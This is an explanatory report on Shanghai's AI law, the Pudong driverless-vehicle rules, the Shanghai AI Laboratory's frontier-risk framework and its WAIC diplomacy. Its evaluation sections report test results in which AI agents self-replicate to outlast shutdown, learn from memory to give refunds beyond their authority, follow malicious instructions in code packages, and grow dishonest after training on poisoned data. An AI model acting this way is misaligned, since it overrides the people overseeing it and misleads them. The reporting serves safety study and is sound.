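# Shanghai's AI rules, the World AI Conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

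## What can Shanghai regulate, and what do its AI rules require?

Shanghai, a city of around 25 million people on China's east coast, is one of four Chinese municipalities that rank as provinces and answer directly to the central government. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a trade fair and policy meeting, has taken place there every year since 2018. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in the city, builds the Intern family of AI models and studies AI safety. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

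Shanghai's legislature also passed the city's own AI law in 2022. The law's importance depends on how much power the central government leaves to the city, and it leaves the city rather little control over AI services.

### National rules, and the room they leave

China regulates AI through general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and through narrower measures, rather than through a single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the narrower measures as they stood in 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued most of them. The first, in 2022, covered recommendation algorithms. Later ones cover deepfakes and other synthetic media, generative AI services for the public, labels on AI-generated content and, since July 2026, companion chatbots.

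These national measures set most of the important rules for a company about to launch a chatbot, including what the model may not produce and what data it may be trained on. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also file it with the regulator and, in some cases, pass a security assessment before launch. A comprehensive national AI law is still some way off. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's standing committee promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026).

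Shanghai enforces national AI rules locally. The city's cyberspace office handles the filings that those rules require from local companies. It had completed 157 filings by 3 April 2026, up from 150 in mid-March, and had coached more than 100 companies through the requirements one by one, according to Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a “Nascent Industry”* (2026), a translation of an article in the state magazine Outlook Weekly. The city's internet regulator also takes part in the national campaign against AI misconduct and published some of the first figures on it, as MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* reported.

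A Chinese province or municipality may pass regulations that do not conflict with national law. Within that limit, it can spend money, organise its departments, open its data and add detail to national rules. Pudong New Area, the large district in eastern Shanghai, is the exception. On 10 June 2021, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress authorised Shanghai's legislature to write regulations for Pudong alone. The stated purpose was to support the district's "bold trials, breakthroughs and independent reform" (quoted in Caixin Global, *Shanghai gets greater power to test out reforms*, 2021).

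Within two weeks, the city's legislature passed its own decision on using the power. Shanghai would now have one kind of local law for the whole city and another for Pudong, according to the Pudong New Area government's *Pudong receives major legislation boost to reform and opening-up* (2021). Pudong's laws can go further. According to SHINE's *Relaxed rules for Pudong explained*, legislators can adapt national laws and rules to suit the district, as long as they respect the constitution and the basic principles of national law.

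### The 2022 Regulations, article by article

The AI law applies to the whole city, so its drafters did not have that extra freedom. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (the 2022 Regulations) on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. Seven of the 72 articles concern governance and security. Most of the others concern chips, data, staff, finance, and the use of AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and their usual verbs are "support", "encourage" and "explore".

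Article 2 defines AI as the theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive an environment, and acquire and use knowledge "to obtain the best outcomes". Article 71 ties this definition to the technologies in a State Council development plan, including machine learning, computer vision and virtual reality. The definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter. No article bases duties on a model's size or capability, which is unsurprising because legislators finished the text two months before ChatGPT appeared. The rules therefore do not separately address frontier risk, meaning the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

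Under Article 9, people and companies may innovate in AI in any way that national or city rules do not explicitly prohibit. The city's economy and informatization department, which oversees the AI sector, is to "explore" a negative list of what is off limits in AI research and application. Under Article 13, departments must write procedures for supplying public computing power and make sure that small and medium-sized companies can get it easily.

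Article 16 is the closest provision to a transparency rule for algorithms, but it is voluntary. It "encourages" owners of algorithms that affect the public interest to send officials an evaluation report and to explain each algorithm's principle and purpose in terms the public can follow. Article 50 makes Pudong the testing ground for driverless vehicles in commercial service, AI medical instruments, drones and unmanned ships, and for methods of valuing assets such as data sets and models.

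The firm obligations come near the end. Article 67 bars products and services that endanger state or public security, threaten a user's safety or property, invade privacy, or discriminate by ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief. It also bars algorithmic price discrimination and consumer fraud, and any use of synthetic media that the state prohibits. Article 68 requires companies that identify people by biometric data, or supply the technology for it, to have secure technical safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms. Under Article 69, employers that use AI to help with recruitment, promotion or discipline may not set discriminatory conditions.

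National law already contained much of what these duties require. The 2022 Regulations set no fines of their own, so an official who wants to punish a breach has to use another statute.

Article 66 provides for an expert committee on AI ethics. Its members would draft ethical guidelines, assess risks in areas such as health and public safety, advise companies and government departments, and educate the public. They would have no power to approve or block products.

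### Article 65: tiers, sandboxes and forgiven offences

The three paragraphs of Article 65 contain nearly everything in the law that resembles a regulatory system specific to Shanghai. Under the first, the city government and its departments must keep revising their rules as the technology changes. They are also to explore governing AI by tiers of risk and using regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.

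The second paragraph creates the risk tiers. High-risk products and services go on a list and undergo a compliance review, which must follow the principle of "necessity, legitimacy and controllability". Medium- and low-risk ones are subject to disclosure beforehand and control afterwards, so that they can reach trial use sooner. The city government is to write the procedures separately.

The third paragraph lets departments list minor offences in AI development that will bring no administrative penalty. Officials would respond to these with criticism, guidance or a face-to-face meeting. *Shanghai heads for AI high ground* (Wang, 2022) quotes Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer, who defended the idea by arguing that research involves constantly making mistakes. His argument is fair for research but weaker for a company that has mishandled its customers' data, and the paragraph does not limit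 the list to research.

Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that opens the doors of apartment blocks, and officials have put it on the high-risk list. The company then faces a compliance review. A reviewer applying the three words of the principle would ask whether the building needs face recognition when key cards would do, whether the company has a lawful basis for holding residents' face data, and whether somebody can correct the system when it locks out the wrong person. This is only a plausible reading, since the article does not specify a reviewer, a deadline or a consequence of failure.

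The lighter route applies to the minutes tool. Its maker discloses the product in advance, puts it into use, and answers to the authorities later if something goes wrong. The procedures would have to settle who receives the disclosure and how detailed it must be. If the first version lacks a required notice and that lapse is on the no-penalty list, the authorities speak to the maker about it but don't impose a fine.

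The example can only suppose which tier a product falls into, because Article 65 contains no criteria for sorting products. It sets no threshold of users, no test of how sensitive the data are and no measure of likely harm. Face recognition that unlocks a phone and face recognition that searches a crowd could be placed in the same tier or in different ones. A change of use raises the same problem. If an employer began to score staff for promotion on the basis of the meeting minutes, Article 69 would apply at once, but it would be unclear whether the tool had become high-risk. The maker of the door system must provide the biometric safeguards of Article 68 whatever the system's tier, and must also obey national law on personal information.

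### What the city has carried out

Four years later, the tiers appear not to have been put into practice. No Article 65 procedures or list of high-risk products have turned up. Nor have any guidelines or other output from the Article 66 ethics committee, or evidence that the committee exists. This is weak evidence of inaction, because departments can work from unpublished documents. Still, companies can hardly prepare for a review if they cannot find its rules. It is also unclear whether any department has drawn up the no-penalty list.

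The law does not seem to have been amended. In December 2024, the city's online policy library had a copy of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) with only the original adoption note, and no later amendment has been found.

Shanghai has expert bodies on AI, but the known ones are older than the law. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) records the launch of a security committee in July 2019. The commission's *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022) shows that the strategy committee Article 7 provides for was already meeting in February 2022.

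Shanghai has done much to follow up on the promotional side of its 2022 Regulations. The municipal government's action plan of December 2024, *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024) ("Modeling Shanghai"), is partly meant to implement the Regulations and sets targets for computing power, shared training data and start-up incubators. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's report on 2025 has a passage on the city's improving "governance system", which lists documents on wider use of AI, cloud computing, open-source software, robots and AI in manufacturing. Officials evidently use "governance" to mean more than controlling risk.

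The central government has since made rules on the subject that Article 66 was supposed to cover. Ten national departments adopted trial measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments*, and issued them at the beginning of April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has a full translation. Universities, companies and other bodies whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up their own ethics committees. A project leader applies to the committee, which normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse. An organisation without a capable committee must use an outside service centre.

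Three kinds of development need a second review by outside experts:

- human–machine systems with a significant effect on behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision systems in settings where safety or health is at risk

Centrally controlled state-owned enterprises apply to national departments for this second review. Other Shanghai companies apply to whichever municipal department the city government designates, because the measures assign "local" duties to provincial-level departments. That department may also write detailed local rules and hand the casework to a service centre. Under a large exemption, a product that must already go through a national filing or approval that includes ethical requirements may not need the second review.

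The Geopolitechs translation contains no role for a municipal committee like the one in Article 66. The city could draw on such a committee for experts or guidelines, but each organisation's own committee makes the decisions, and the designated department is responsible for oversight. The national list also fills part of the gap left by Article 65 by identifying specific kinds of high-risk work. But it applies to research and development, so it does not replace a review of products on sale. The apartment-door system would not obviously fall under any of the list's three headings.

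### Why "first" needs a qualifier

The 2022 Regulations were China's first provincial-level AI law, as Chinese officials and state media say. Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province that ranks below provincial level, adopted an AI law on 30 August 2022, about three weeks before Shanghai, so the title of China Justice Observer's *Shanghai Promulgates China's First Local Regulations on AI Industry* (2022) is inaccurate. Shanghai's law was still the first to take effect, because Shenzhen's did not come into force until 1 November.

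The Shanghai and Shenzhen laws are very similar. AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), an English text of the Shenzhen law, also requires evaluation in advance for high-risk uses, and disclosure and later tracking for the rest. Like Shanghai's law, it leaves the detailed measures for the city government to write separately.

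Shenzhen's regulations are stricter than Shanghai's in several places. They require anyone who supplies an algorithm for public decisions, or for business that involves the public interest, to explain it to the public in simple terms, which Shanghai only encourages. Developers must review the ethical safety and risks of their own products. Shenzhen's ethics committee has the task of supervising how companies apply ethical norms, as well as advising them. The difference also shows in the introductions to the two translations by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The introduction to *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) stresses ethical guidelines against discrimination and invasion of privacy, while the one to *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), on Shanghai, stresses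 computing, finance and talent.

### Pilot zones and cars with nobody aboard

Shanghai also has two national AI pilot zones, both designated in 2019, where the central government wants to try out AI policies and uses before they spread. According to the Fudan University article, the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a citywide zone to develop new AI technology, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology backed one in Pudong to apply AI in industry. Neither designation gives the city power to make law, but both help it join national trials early. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a trial of the new ethics-review system in provincial-level regions that have a zone of the Pudong type, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua names no regions, but Shanghai meets the condition. The tasks include local review rules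 and service centres, so the city now has a national assignment to do some of the work that its own law left open.

The outcome was different for driverless vehicles in Pudong, where the city had both the power to make rules and an industry waiting for them. China's road traffic law is written for vehicles with a licensed driver. On 23 November 2022, Shanghai's legislature, the Municipal People's Congress, used its special authority to adopt the *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) on driverless vehicles, which took effect in February 2023. Their opening article bases them on the "basic principles" of national law, a looser link than the one in the citywide AI law.

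The provisions cover vehicles with no driver or safety officer inside. To apply, a company must have independent legal status, technical capability, suitable vehicles and insurance. It must also monitor the vehicles remotely and employ people who can take control in an emergency, each with a driving licence for that type of vehicle. Article 6 does not specify how many vehicles each person may oversee. One operator of driverless trucks told CGTN (2023) that a single employee was watching five trucks and would be able to watch 50 later that year.

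The company then declares that its vehicle is safe, and officials confirm the declaration with help from outside institutions and experts. Each of the first three stages requires a new confirmation.

| Stage | What the vehicle may do | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Drive on designated roads without outside passengers or real freight | Tests with a driver aboard |
| Demonstration application | Carry passengers or freight on trial, once the company has told clients of the risks | Driverless road testing |
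| Demonstration operation | Carry passengers or freight for a fee, in a fairly fixed area and at fairly fixed times | Demonstration application and a vehicle operation certificate |
| Commercial operation | Run as a transport business | Market access for the vehicle, registration and a transport licence |

To move up through the first three stages, a vehicle must cover a set mileage or time without breaking traffic law, causing an accident, or needing human operators to intervene more often than a set rate. After a software update that affects safety, the company must obtain a new confirmation.

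After a crash, the company must stop the vehicle at once and, within two hours, upload video of at least the 90 seconds before the accident. The police assign responsibility under ordinary traffic law. If they hold the vehicle's side responsible, the company that owns the vehicle pays the victim first, so the victim does not have to work out whether the hardware or software failed. The company may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer of the driving system or the manufacturer. For traffic violations, the police deal with the vehicle's owner or manager.

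Pudong then issued detailed implementing rules, as SHINE's *Pudong issues detailed rules for driverless vehicles on open roads* reported. Article 65 seems to lack such rules. On 26 July 2025, officials issued a batch of demonstration operation licences for driverless taxis and freight. The Pudong New Area government's *Shanghai to expand autonomous driving areas in Pudong New Area* (2025) presented them as a clear advance on earlier pilots with a driver present. SMM, a metals-market news service, named Pony.ai, Baidu Apollo and SAIC AI Lab among the companies that could now charge for rides. The city also planned to open all of Pudong's roads to testing by the end of 2025, except for key areas such as the Lujiazui financial district. Paid rides under these licences belong to the third stage, so they fall short of ordinary commercial operation. MLex reported that the national legislature put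 a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on its agenda for 2026, so Shanghai may not always need its exception.

### Guidelines for humanoid robots

The Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines, released at WAIC in July 2024, are a much softer instrument. Shanghai industry organisations drafted them with the city's law society. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that their robots protect human dignity and do not threaten human safety. They should also set up risk-warning and emergency-response systems, and train users to operate the robots ethically and lawfully.

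No legislature or government department enacted the guidelines, so a maker does not commit an offence merely by ignoring them. They fit the approach of Article 42 of the 2022 Regulations, under which city departments encourage industry bodies to write standards for grading robots' intelligence and testing their safety. Firmer technical requirements would normally have to come from the national level. According to Legal 500, China's standards administration issues both mandatory standards and recommended ones, which are not binding but which regulators and companies often consult.

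## Who builds AI in Shanghai, and what safety work do they do?

Shanghai promotes its AI industry mainly with investment and cheap computing power. A 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) municipal fund invests in smaller funds, which back AI companies from their first months to maturity. The city also gives out 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers for rented computing power, according to the state-media article that Fudan University translated. Companies can use the machines first and pay later.

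In mid-2025 the city's economy and informatization commission added 12 measures. They cover cheaper computing power, wider use of large models and help with buying good training data, as summarised in Shanghai Weekly Bulletin's *Shanghai unveils 12 new measures to boost AI development* (2025). In a May 2026 directive, Shanghai promised more computing infrastructure and more money from the AI industry fund for AI-related professional services, according to MLex's *Shanghai unveils AI push for services sector in new policy directive* (2026). Article 13 of the 2022 Regulations is the legal basis for supplying public computing power.

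The "Modeling Shanghai" plan of December 2024 set a target of more than 100 exaflops of AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. (One exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) By spring 2026 the city's platform for sharing computing power could draw on 140 exaflops, so the city appears to have met the target. The total is hard to interpret because it combines different kinds of chips, and a chip can perform several times as many operations a second at lower precision. The total also doesn't show how much of the capacity a company could use at once to train a single large model.

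The same article put the 2025 output of Shanghai's 394 larger AI companies at more than 637 billion yuan, up 39.5 percent in a year.

### The companies, and the chips they can get

SenseTime, which Tang Xiaoou co-founded in Hong Kong in 2014, became known for face recognition and now also builds the SenseNova family of large models. It has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since December 2021. The US government put it on an export blacklist in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and in 2021 barred Americans from investing in it.

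MiniMax and StepFun are younger companies that build general-purpose models. MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in early 2026. Its M2.1 model has 230 billion parameters and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026, the largest single round for a Chinese large-model company in 12 months.

Three Shanghai AI chip designers also went public around the turn of the year: MetaX on Shanghai's STAR Market, and Biren Technology and Iluvatar CoreX in Hong Kong. Biren has been on the US export blacklist since October 2023, which cuts it off from foreign chip factories that depend on American technology.

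The main difficulty for model builders is buying the best Nvidia chips. The US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022 and has changed the rules several times. At WAIC in 2026, Sixth Tone found companies working to make models trained mainly on Nvidia chips run better on Chinese ones. Many seemed more interested in cheaper models than in the most powerful ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says the shortage of leading chips affects safety evaluation as well as training and everyday use. A developer short of chips has a commercial reason to use them to serve customers before running safety tests.

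### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020. Tang Xiaoou led it until his death in December 2023, and his leadership gave it a close early link with SenseTime. His successor, Zhou Bowen, had run AI research at the online retailer JD.com and taught at Tsinghua University. We found no figure for the laboratory's total budget.

The laboratory released its first large language model, InternLM, in 2023. Later branches of the Intern family handle images as well as text, and Intern-S1, released in July 2025, is designed for scientific work. Science has since become the laboratory's main focus. In 2026 it opened its computing power, data and models to outside researchers under a programme named after Mount Everest (Qomolangma). One joint project built an AI agent for developing energy-storage materials, and a power station is already using its results.

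The laboratory also has an unusually large safety programme for an institute that builds models. Zhou sits on the steering committee of an international statement of research priorities (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *Singapore Consensus 2026*).

### The 45-degree line

Zhou presented the idea behind this programme at WAIC in July 2024. Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou then developed it in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The idea is that AI should gain safety as fast as capability, following the diagonal on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Zhou accepted that AI would stray from the line for short periods, but he thought a long stretch below it would be dangerous and a long stretch above it would hold back useful technology. He thought AI was well below the line.

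The paper sorts safety research into three layers, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from noticing patterns, through intervening, to imagining what would have happened otherwise:

- **Approximate alignment:** training brings a model's behaviour roughly into line with human values.
- **Intervenable:** people can inspect what the model is doing and correct it.
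- **Reflectable:** the model can examine its own reasoning and consider what would follow from acting differently.

On top of these layers, the paper defines five levels of trustworthiness, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A system that only labels X-rays needs the first level, while a group of agents that negotiate with one another would need all five.

The angle is the weak point, because a slope of 45 degrees means something only if both axes have the same unit, and no such unit exists. Researchers can score a model on a mathematics exam and count how often it refuses to explain how to make a poison, but there is no reason to treat ten points on one test as equal to ten on the other. Rescaling either axis changes the slope. Safety also may not fit on one axis. In the laboratory's own 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of ten models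 at cyberattacks and the only one of 11 that never misbehaved in a test of agents with long-term memory.

The law is best read as advice to put more effort into safety as capability grows. A developer could not use it to decide whether to release a particular model. The laboratory has separate thresholds for that decision.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Version 1.0 appeared in July 2025, version 1.5 in February 2026 and version 2.0 in July 2026. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, which arise from how AI systems and society interact.

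A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. According to a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Version 2.0 specifies red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

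Assessors place a model in a zone by considering together where it runs, who or what could cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. For example, a model that is good at finding mistakes in virology experiments may cause little concern if it runs inside a vaccine company, for staff whose identity the company knows. If anyone can use the same model anonymously, it could help someone who keeps failing to grow a dangerous virus, so it could move to a worse zone.

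Each zone has consequences:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment, for example by checking users' identities and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control |

Under the framework, developers should also have internal risk committees and review boards. The developer still decides whether to stop, even though it has the most to lose by stopping.

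### What the evaluations found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), published in July 2025, reported the laboratory's first tests. It evaluated 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas and found none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a system secretly pursues its own aim while helping to develop AI. Most were yellow for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were yellow for self-replication or strategic deception. The evaluators could not rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry. They also noted that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between agents.

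*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated five of the areas in February 2026 but not biology and chemistry, where the verdicts were least certain. It covers 13 models, including MiniMax-M2.1, though not every model took every test. Its overview table omits the first report's column of risk zones, which makes it harder to tell which zone a score falls in.

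They tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks in 32 environments. Seventeen contained a single real-world software flaw. Seven contained several machines, in most cases including some with no flaw. Five required the agent to break into one machine to reach the next, and three had a commercial-grade firewall in the way. Agents had five attempts at each task. The total score runs from 0 to 1 and weights the four groups at 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. No agent completed the longest attack, which ran through two connected networks.

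According to the text, no model got past a firewall, but in the table of scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each have one success in three. Their totals add up only if those successes are counted. MiniMax's one firewall success makes up over 40 percent of its score.

To measure persuasion, the evaluators had each model try to change another AI model's opinion, and then its vote. Success rates ranged from 82 to 99 percent for opinions and from 65 to 94 percent for votes. These figures are weak evidence of how easily the same models would sway people. Liu and colleagues attribute the results partly to AI models being trained to please whoever is talking to them.

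The memory test is more worrying because nobody attacks the agent. The agent stores actions that earned good feedback and looks them up when it gets a similar task. In customer service, it can learn this way to give refunds it has no authority to give. Before building up these memories, ten of the 11 models behaved safely in every customer-service case. Afterwards, ten of the 11 behaved unsafely in at least 90 percent of them. The test had only 40 cases across four fields, so one case can change a field's score by about ten percentage points, but a jump from zero to 90 or 100 percent is too large to be due to chance.

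In a larger test, with 371 cases, agents looked for useful code online and came across packages containing malicious instructions. Between 82 and 95 percent of the time they went ahead. A written safety reminder helped some models enormously and others hardly at all:

| Model | Cyberattack score (0–1) | Changed another model's opinion | Unsafe in customer service after building up memory | Used malicious code, before → after a reminder |
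|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 98.8% | 0% | 86% → 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 82.6% | 100% | 84% → 21% |
| Qwen3-max | 0.190 | 95.5% | 100% | 94% → 65% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.161 | 98.8% | 100% | 95% → 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.153 | 95.3% | 100% | 82% → 66% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reminders give only superficial protection. This is true of the memory test, where most unsafe behaviour in customer service and medicine persisted despite the reminder, but it is too broad for malicious code, where the reminder nearly solved the problem for two of the models.

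In another experiment, the evaluators trained four open-weight models on good examples mixed with a small share of wrong medical answers. They then tested the models' honesty by checking whether they would contradict what they evidently believed when put under pressure. Even when only 1 percent of the examples were bad, dishonesty in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was about 30 points higher than in the original model. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it. A company that trains a model on customer conversations could introduce the same fault without noticing.

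The self-replication test used an older set of models. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers and was told to keep that service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, set up a separate new copy of itself in 70 percent of trials, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50 percent. The results show that these models could copy themselves within a cluster they already controlled, but they are poor evidence that a model would try to without instructions to keep the service running.

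The evaluators also tested defences. In one, an attacking agent breaks into a system and writes a report, and a defending agent uses the report to repair the flaw. After five rounds, the defender had fixed 90 percent of the test cases without breaking the service. When agents simply cooperated on repairs, up to 60 percent of their fixes broke the service.

All these results describe models available by the end of January 2026, and they quickly became outdated. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

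Neither version of the laboratory's report lists any of its own Intern models among those tested. The laboratory may have evaluated them elsewhere, but readers cannot compare them with competitors' models on these tests.

### SafeWork-R1

With SafeWork-R1, released in July 2025, the laboratory tried to show that a model's safety and capability can improve together. Its researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. They first taught it to reason step by step, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate models scored the answers for safety, values and factual knowledge. In later stages, they trained it to reason more briefly and to look up outside information when it was unsure.

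The laboratory reported an average improvement of 46.54 percent over the original model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability. It also reported better safety scores than GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and repeated the method on three other base models. These results are good evidence against the belief that safety training must make a model less useful. They don't show that the model is on a 45-degree line, because nobody can say what gain in capability would match a 46.54 percent gain in safety. The benchmarks mostly concern harmful requests and questions of values, so a model could do well on them and still pick up bad habits from its own memory, as most of the agents did in the 2026 tests.

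### Who is bound by any of this?

No company is legally required to follow the framework, and the national rules on AI services do not adopt its red lines. No Shanghai company is known to have adopted the framework voluntarily, and SenseTime, MiniMax and StepFun are not known to have published any frontier-risk tests. MiniMax did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 international summit in Seoul, promising to publish its own plan for handling severe risks, but it is not known to have done so. At least 12 AI companies had such plans by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

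Z.AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, is the clearest case of a company working with the framework. It wrote the November 2026 companion document with Concordia AI. That August, it had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then to other users through its own service, and finally as published weights. The companion document is advice to developers in general, so Z.AI did not make a binding promise by helping to write it.

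Outsiders have tested MiniMax more than the other Shanghai companies, with mixed results. In one of the laboratory's experiments, an agent running on M2.1 followed only one of 30 malicious instructions hidden on web pages, the best result of four models. It did much worse with malicious code, as the table shows. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which draws on Concordia AI's platform, found that MiniMax's risk scores for cyberattacks rose early and then fell. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI has no models to defend, but it co-wrote the framework, so it is not a neutral judge of whether the framework's risk categories are right.

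MiniMax would have trouble applying the yellow-zone measures to M2.1 even if it wanted to, because identity checks and filters work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run it without these safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of open-weight models set lower thresholds, remove dangerous material before training, and test what a skilled attacker could get out of the model by retraining it. They advise a restricted or staged release for models in the yellow zone. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall it, even if it turns out to belong in the red zone.

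## What happens at the World AI Conference, and what have its declarations achieved?

WAIC combines a trade show, a meeting of governments and a large programme of expert forums. The central government has backed it since it began in 2018, when Xi Jinping, China's leader, sent a letter for the opening. Xi wrote that AI would raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries would have to explore them together, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026).

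For several years the conference did more for industry than for diplomacy. Shanghai's AI plan for 2019–2021 treated it as a way to attract people and technology from around the world. In 2019 Alibaba founder Jack Ma debated Elon Musk on stage.

In 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance to the conference, and Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the event. Nobody of that rank had attended before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Li returned in 2025. Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference, where the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also spoke.

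Six central ministries and commissions, the national internet regulator, two national science bodies and the city government jointly hosted the 2026 conference, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). Shanghai still plays an unusually large part. The Sinica podcast *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) calls the conference "Shanghai's baby" and contrasts it with the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the internet regulator runs.

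| Year | Opened by | Attendance at the government meeting | Main text | Business reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Li Qiang | No count found | Shanghai Declaration | Agreements worth over 40 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Li Qiang | Over 30 countries and international organisations, besides China | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Intended purchases of about 16 billion yuan |
| 2026 | Xi Jinping | About 80 countries and international organisations | Chair's Statement | Intended purchases of 20.36 billion yuan |

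The 2025 purchases figure is calculated from the 25 percent rise that China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported for 2026. The 2024 figure probably counts something else, so the lower 2025 figure does not show that business collapsed. Intended purchases also may not lead to contracts.

The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organisations, and 1,568 experts took part, 432 of them foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The organisers had forecast more than 140 forums and held 158. At the exhibition, 1,117 companies showed their products.

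China Daily reported over 400,000 visitors to the conference, but Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* called them visits, and the Sinica podcast put ticket numbers at about 200,000. The larger figure therefore probably counts many people more than once, as does the figure of 3 billion online views.

### Three events under one name

Most visitors see only the trade show. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in *Forum* (DigiChina, 2026) that the crowds at the 2026 conference were looking at humanoid robots in the exhibition hall while officials and academics spoke in a separate building across the street.

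The government meeting is smaller and more guarded. In 2025 China's science minister, a vice foreign minister and Shanghai's mayor addressed the visiting delegations. Most of the published discussion was about closing the AI gap between richer and poorer countries. Concordia AI found no immediate results from the meeting, though the vice foreign minister invited countries to help design the organisation that became WAICO.

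Universities, companies and non-profit groups organise many of the forums. Speakers there can be franker than a minister, but a forum's conclusions commit only the people who endorse them. Ministries back a few flagship sessions, which carry more political weight.

### The Shanghai Declaration of 2024

Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced the declaration at the opening ceremony on 4 July 2024. The declaration uses "we agree" and "we will" throughout, but it is hard to tell who "we" are because the full text, in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has no list of signatories. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) says the city "released" it, while the Shanghai government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) says the event adopted it. Without a list of countries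 that accepted it, the declaration is best read as the hosts' position.

The declaration has five parts. The longest, on development, promises joint research, training and platforms for sharing technology. It also includes points that matter to China in its dispute with the United States, such as avoiding "technical barriers" and distributing AI infrastructure fairly. Under the declaration, each country should be free to write AI laws that suit its own conditions.

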